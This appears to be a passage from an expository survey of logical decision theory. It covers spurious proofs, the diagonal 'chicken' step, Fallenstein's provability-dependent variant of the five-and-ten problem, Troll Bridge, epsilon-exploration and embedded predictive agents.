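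If N is huge but has a short definition, Slepnev's agent can succeed by reasoning explicitly about its own running time. It takes one box whenever N exceeds some function of the length of the intended proof. In Slepnev's example this function is doubly exponential, so the source code has to define N using triple exponentials or something more compact. This supports Nesov's idea of deciding early, but only for a predictor that runs the agent and has a time limit that is enormous compared with the length of its own code.

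In May 2012 Nesov tried a design he called a consequentialist formal system, which doesn't need to hide the agent's action. Its decisions are symbols with no fixed meaning, and the system adopts one as an axiom if proving it would lead to the desired outcome. The agent's program watches for the proof and acts on it. A reader worried that Löb's theorem would make the system collapse, then accepted that it wouldn't and thought the design should do well on ASP. But Nesov acknowledged that the system becomes inconsistent once it has worked out how to get the highest utility.

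ASP itself remains difficult. A commenter on orthonormal's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* noted that in two formal models of the problem, the agent's system proves that taking one box yields 0 and doesn't prove that it yields 1,000,000. The agent's system also doesn't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so one could argue that taking both boxes is right. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent's system proves only the bad value, rather than both or neither.

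Demski returned to the idea of deciding early in his 2017 post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which is listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page. The agent chooses a policy within a small, fixed amount of time and only then thinks further. Demski later described this as a compromise, because the best available theory for assigning probabilities to unproved statements guarantees almost nothing about beliefs formed quickly.

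### How long the proofs have to be

Löb's theorem implies that a proof exists, but a program with a limited search can find it only if it is short enough. Critch published a bounded version of the theorem in 2019. Let φ(k) be a statement about a program that searches proofs of up to k symbols, such as "two copies of this program cooperate". If S can prove that, for all large k, φ(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ(k) has such a proof for every k above some threshold.

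In his proof, Critch assumed that S can verify a proof of length n with another proof whose length is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a theorem for one concrete system, an extension of Peano arithmetic. Their theorem bounds the length of the second proof by a polynomial of degree 16 in n, which is much weaker than a proportional bound but sufficient for the result. The proof of this bound takes up 96,000 of their roughly 159,000 lines of Lean.

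Their result shows that the threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of P might have to be, given a proof of k symbols that "if S proves P, then P". An explicit answer would help to show how large a search budget two programs need before they can cooperate, and how long an unguarded agent can search before it could find a Löbian spurious proof. The finite diagonal step doesn't depend on the answer, since its threshold depends only on L.

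A different limit applies in ASP, where the predictor's proof must grow with the agent's search threshold. Nesov's agent takes one box only if its guarded search finds no proof that the predictor expects one box, so to prove that the agent takes one box, the predictor must prove that this search finds nothing. That also proves that S has no contradiction up to about the threshold length, because a contradiction would let S prove anything. Duclaux and colleagues cite a lower bound by Friedman and Pudlák, which says that proving S has no contradiction within n symbols takes at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. This growth is another reason for Nesov's agent to keep its guarded search short. Whether about n symbols are enough is still open, and several of the matches between programs that Duclaux and colleagues study depend on the answer. A predictor that runs the agent needs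 no such proof, provided that the agent stops in time.

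## Testing the agent on problems that punish the diagonal step

In Newcomb's problem and the five-and-ten problem, the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes. The diagonal step causes problems when the payoff also depends on what PA can prove about the agent, or on why the agent acted. Benja Fallenstein and Sam Eisenstat each built such a world.

### A payoff that depends on provability

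Fallenstein's world is a variant of the five-and-ten problem for modal UDT, the proof-based agent that tries outcomes from best to worst. Action 2 always gives the middle of three outcomes. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. With □P for "PA proves P", the outcomes are:

- best: A = 1, and not □(A ≠ 1)
- middle: A = 2
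- worst: A = 1, and □(A ≠ 1)

Action 1 is the right choice. PA is sound, so it never proves A ≠ 1 about an agent that takes action 1, and every such agent gets the best outcome, even a program that does no reasoning. Modal UDT takes action 2, again because of Löb's theorem. Let W be the statement "if A = 1, then □(A ≠ 1)".

1. Suppose PA proves W. Then, by the definition of the worst outcome, PA also proves that action 1 gives the worst outcome.
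2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. PA easily proves that action 2 gives the middle outcome, so the search stops there at the latest. The agent must have returned 1 because PA proves that action 1 gives the best or the middle outcome.
3. PA therefore proves two different outcomes for action 1, so it proves A ≠ 1.
4. This shows that if PA proves W, then W is true. PA can follow the reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves W.

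PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. The agent must also take action 2, since by W, PA would have proved a falsehood if the agent had taken action 1.

The diagonal step works here, since PA does not prove A ≠ 1 and so does not rule the action out in advance. But the agent still gets the action's consequences wrong.

Fallenstein explains this through models of PA, structures in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, but others contain additional, infinitely large numbers. PA proves a statement exactly when it holds in every model, so modal UDT in effect judges an action by all the models in which it takes that action. It takes action 2 in the ordinary numbers, and takes action 1 only in models where one of the extra numbers counts as a proof of A ≠ 1, which triggers the diagonal step implicit in its search. Action 1 gives the worst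 outcome in exactly those models. The diagonal step guarantees that each action is taken in some model, but that model may be a poor guide to what the action would do.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar mistake that involves no logic. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would do many other harmful things. The agent therefore expects going right to end badly, so it goes left. They say something has gone wrong if this is why the agent always goes left.

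One could object that every agent fails somewhere, since for any agent there is an "evil" world that punishes whoever acts as that agent does. Fallenstein answers that such an agent has no better action available, because if its program returned something else, its evil world would punish that instead. In the variant above, the agent does have a better action. If modal UDT searched for proofs in a system stronger than PA, the argument would fail for this particular world, but one can build a matching world for the stronger system.

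The agent also gets no warning. In a world that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise, modal UDT can't prove the outcome of either action, so it falls back on its default. It may choose badly, but the missing proofs show that it doesn't know the consequences. In Fallenstein's variant, PA proves exactly one outcome for each action and rules out neither. Fallenstein's own test for judging an agent from outside, which returns "don't know" when PA rules an action out, therefore returns a definite but wrong answer.

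### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat's example puts the difficulty into a simpler world. He set it out in bare form in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, and Abram Demski retold it with a story in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent can cross a bridge or stay off it. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In code:

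```
world:
    when the agent stays, return 0
    when the agent crosses and PA is consistent, return 10
    when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, return -10
```

Eisenstat's agent crosses if PA proves that crossing gives 10, and otherwise stays. (Demski's agent compares all the utilities it can prove, but the argument is much the same.) The diagonal step is implicit in the agent's proof search, as it is in modal UDT's.

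Let T be the statement "if the agent crosses, then U = −10".

1. Suppose PA proves T, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing gives 10. PA therefore proves two different utilities for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
3. PA can also check the proof that made the agent cross, so it proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
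5. So if PA proves T, then T is true. PA can follow steps 1 to 4, so by Löb's theorem it proves T.

PA is consistent, so it doesn't also prove that crossing gives 10, and the agent stays. If the agent had crossed, the bridge would have held.

Demski doesn't object to the agent's decision not to cross, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which PA can't prove, and this agent acts only on proofs. But the agent is oddly certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it ought to be unsure. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

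Eisenstat traces the error to the inference from "the agent crosses" back to "its proof search succeeded". The search causes the action, so this inference runs from effect to cause. It is logically valid, but it is not what people normally mean when they ask what would happen if they crossed. In a causal model, one answers that question by cutting the links between the action and its causes, then following only its effects. Eisenstat notes that logic has no good equivalent of this cut.

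Limiting the proof search does not help. If the agent searches proofs of up to n symbols, the length of the proof that crossing is bad grows only with the logarithm of n, roughly the space needed to write n down. PA can also prove that crossing gives 10, by running the agent and showing that it stays, but that proof is too long for the agent to find.

### An agent that can weigh the risk

An agent that uses probabilities might be expected to cross if it thinks PA is very likely to be consistent. Demski shows that it doesn't. The agent gives probability 0 to anything that logic refutes, and follows these rules:

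1. If the probability of crossing is 0, cross.
2. If the probability of staying is 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay if they are equal.

Rules 1 and 2 together form a probabilistic diagonal step. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of rule 1.

Suppose again that PA proves T and the agent crosses. The agent's beliefs respect proofs, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. Rule 3 would make it stay, so it must have crossed because of rule 1. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, so T is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves T, and the agent becomes certain that crossing gives −10.

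The argument requires only that the explosion be worse than staying. Even if it were worse by just 0.000001, the agent would refuse to cross and give up a gain of 10, because it treats the explosion as certain if it crosses. The agent doesn't need to know every logical truth, as long as it respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. Changing how it breaks ties doesn't help, since the troll can count a tie as another dumb reason to cross.

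A commenter under Demski's post thought the agent's reasoning was sane. The commenter reasoned that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge would blow up and the agent should not cross. Another commenter argued that an agent built to demand logical certainty does nothing wrong by failing to find it.

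Demski agreed that the reasoning isn't obviously mistaken, but thought that an agent shouldn't judge an action by first assuming that only a mad version of itself would take it. Suppose a chess player can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queen, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. This is circular, because the move looks foolish only until the player works out its consequences.

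The commenter replied that a player without a proof might reasonably distrust queen sacrifices. Demski accepted that this rule of thumb can be useful, and that the purely logical agent might turn out to be sane, since it would never knowingly take a risk. But the probabilistic agent can take risks, and it has no reason except the circular argument to think crossing is foolish. The probabilistic agent seems the stronger case against the diagonal step, because it clearly makes the wrong choice.

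### From the diagonal step to random exploration

It is tempting to have the agent cross now and then to find out that the bridge is safe. This is epsilon-exploration, and Demski connects it to the diagonal step through a chain of four rules:

1. The agent takes any action that it proves it will not take.
2. The agent takes any action to which it gives probability 0. For an agent that gives probability 0 only to what it can refute, nothing has changed.
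3. The agent takes any action whose probability is below a small number, epsilon. It has little experience of such actions, so its expectations about them are unreliable.
4. The agent takes each action at random with probability epsilon. The unpredictability now comes from outside instead of from the agent's own probabilities.

The diagonal step ensures that an agent can reason about each action without contradiction, and exploration gives it some experience of each. Demski and Garrabrant recommend implementing exploration with a rule much like the third, under which an agent that is too sure of which action it will take must choose a different one. They stress that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary decisions.

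Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows what exploration adds. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on them. Suppose an agent uses one to choose between the five and the ten, and a trader that starts with most of the money bets that taking the ten would turn out worse. The agent takes the five, so the market cancels all bets about what the ten would bring. The trader never loses money, and the agent can keep taking the five forever. With exploration, the agent sometimes takes the ten, the trader loses money, and the agent learns to take the ten almost every time.

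Exploration doesn't get the agent over Troll Bridge, however, because an agent that crosses to explore isn't crossing because it thinks crossing is a good idea. Demski's troll therefore blows up the bridge when the agent crosses to explore, as well as when PA is inconsistent. If PA proves that crossing gives −10, the agent would cross only to explore or because PA is inconsistent, so crossing does give −10, and Löb's theorem applies as before. Demski reports that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the Löbian proof and stop.

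An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards without reasoning about proofs, can also fail here, since every exploratory crossing ends in an explosion. But if it starts out confident enough that crossing is good, it crosses and keeps crossing, whereas the logical agent ends up refusing to cross no matter what it believed at the start.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, in a world where everyone explores. The interviewer can read the agent's source code and wants someone who would never steal. A theft that happens only through exploration might benefit the agent, because the interviewer can't foresee it or might not think a single anomaly worth punishing. But the interviewer won't hire an agent whose policy is to steal. The agent learns from its random thefts that stealing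 is beneficial, when it needs to know what happens to agents that steal predictably.

Garrabrant's version is close to Newcomb's problem. The agent chooses between a five and a ten, and gets a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the five. The predictor knows exactly as much as the agent, so it doesn't know when the agent will explore. On any given occasion, the prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes, so the ten brings in more. The agent learns to take the ten and misses the larger reward. Garrabrant also worries that, in practice, taking every bad action with probability epsilon could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions.

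### Contradictions that go through something else

Chris Leong makes a different objection in *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*. Suppose an agent pictures the number it is about to choose just before choosing it, and at no other time. Brain scans might let someone prove that it will picture 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. But if it chooses 10, it must picture 10. Assuming that it chooses 10 then leads to a contradiction, from which one can prove anything about the ten's value. Leong argues that the diagonal step doesn't prevent this, because the agent has proved something only about the picture. A perfect predictor could take the place of the picture, since its prediction also matches the choice.

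The objection works against an agent that checks only whether it has already written down a proof about its action, but not against the oracle agent. If S proves that the agent will picture 5, and that choosing 10 would rule this out, then S also proves that the agent does not choose 10. The oracle reports this, and the agent chooses 10. Nesov's finite version, with its threshold of 2L + c, is also safe, regardless of how the spurious proof proceeds.

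Leong's broader complaint is harder to answer. He calls the step a hack because it removes one contradiction without giving a way to work out what would happen if the agent acted differently. Troll Bridge supports his complaint, since the agent still goes wrong there even though the step has removed the contradiction.

### Keeping the step or dropping it

Demski argues from these examples that an agent without the diagonal step is open to spurious proofs, while an agent with it is open to Troll Bridge arguments. Demski considers dropping the step too severe, because spurious proofs are much more common. They can arise even when an agent is just choosing between two bills, whereas Troll Bridge arises only when the outcome depends on the agent's reasons for acting. Benson-Tilsen's result that only the diagonal step guarantees the best choice is another reason to keep it, at least for the simple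 agents the result covers.

A full account of what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true might make the diagonal step unnecessary. Eisenstat's example was a reply to one proposed account, Garrabrant's conjecture that short proofs show the real consequences of an action. Demski also considers the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard and that agents will have to remain vulnerable to it.

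Another response is to let the agent's beliefs follow logic only loosely, so that the Löbian argument fails. Demski finds this unprincipled because tightening the link between beliefs and proofs should be an improvement, but here it would make the agent's decisions much worse.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, handle untaken actions without a diagonal step. Their agents learn to predict their own actions along with everything else, and judge an action by what they would expect to observe after taking it. This expectation is undefined for an action with probability 0, so Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent's beliefs give every possible history of actions and observations some positive probability. An agent meets this requirement if it gives some probability to the hypothesis that everything,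 including its own behaviour, is random. Unlike the diagonal step, this requirement changes only what the agent believes.

As the agent learns, the probability it assigns to an action it never takes can shrink towards 0. At 0, the action's expected payoff is undefined, so Meulemans and colleagues define it as a limit, using beliefs that give the action ever smaller probabilities. The limit depends on which beliefs one chooses. Suppose two identical agents always cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. If the beliefs give the remaining probability to both agents defecting, each agent expects the other to defect if it does, so cooperating is best. If they give it to one agent defecting alone, that agent expects to gain by defecting.

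These agents don't search for proofs, so Löbian proofs can't mislead them the way they mislead modal UDT. They can still hold what the paper calls dogmatic beliefs, such as the belief that any change in behaviour would be catastrophic. An agent that believes this never changes its behaviour, so it never finds out that it is wrong. In the paper's most general setting, for any environment and any deterministic behaviour, there are beliefs that make the behaviour look best and that experience never contradicts. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that their agents need robust exploration to test such beliefs, and suggest adapting methods such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to how likely it seems and acts as if it were true.
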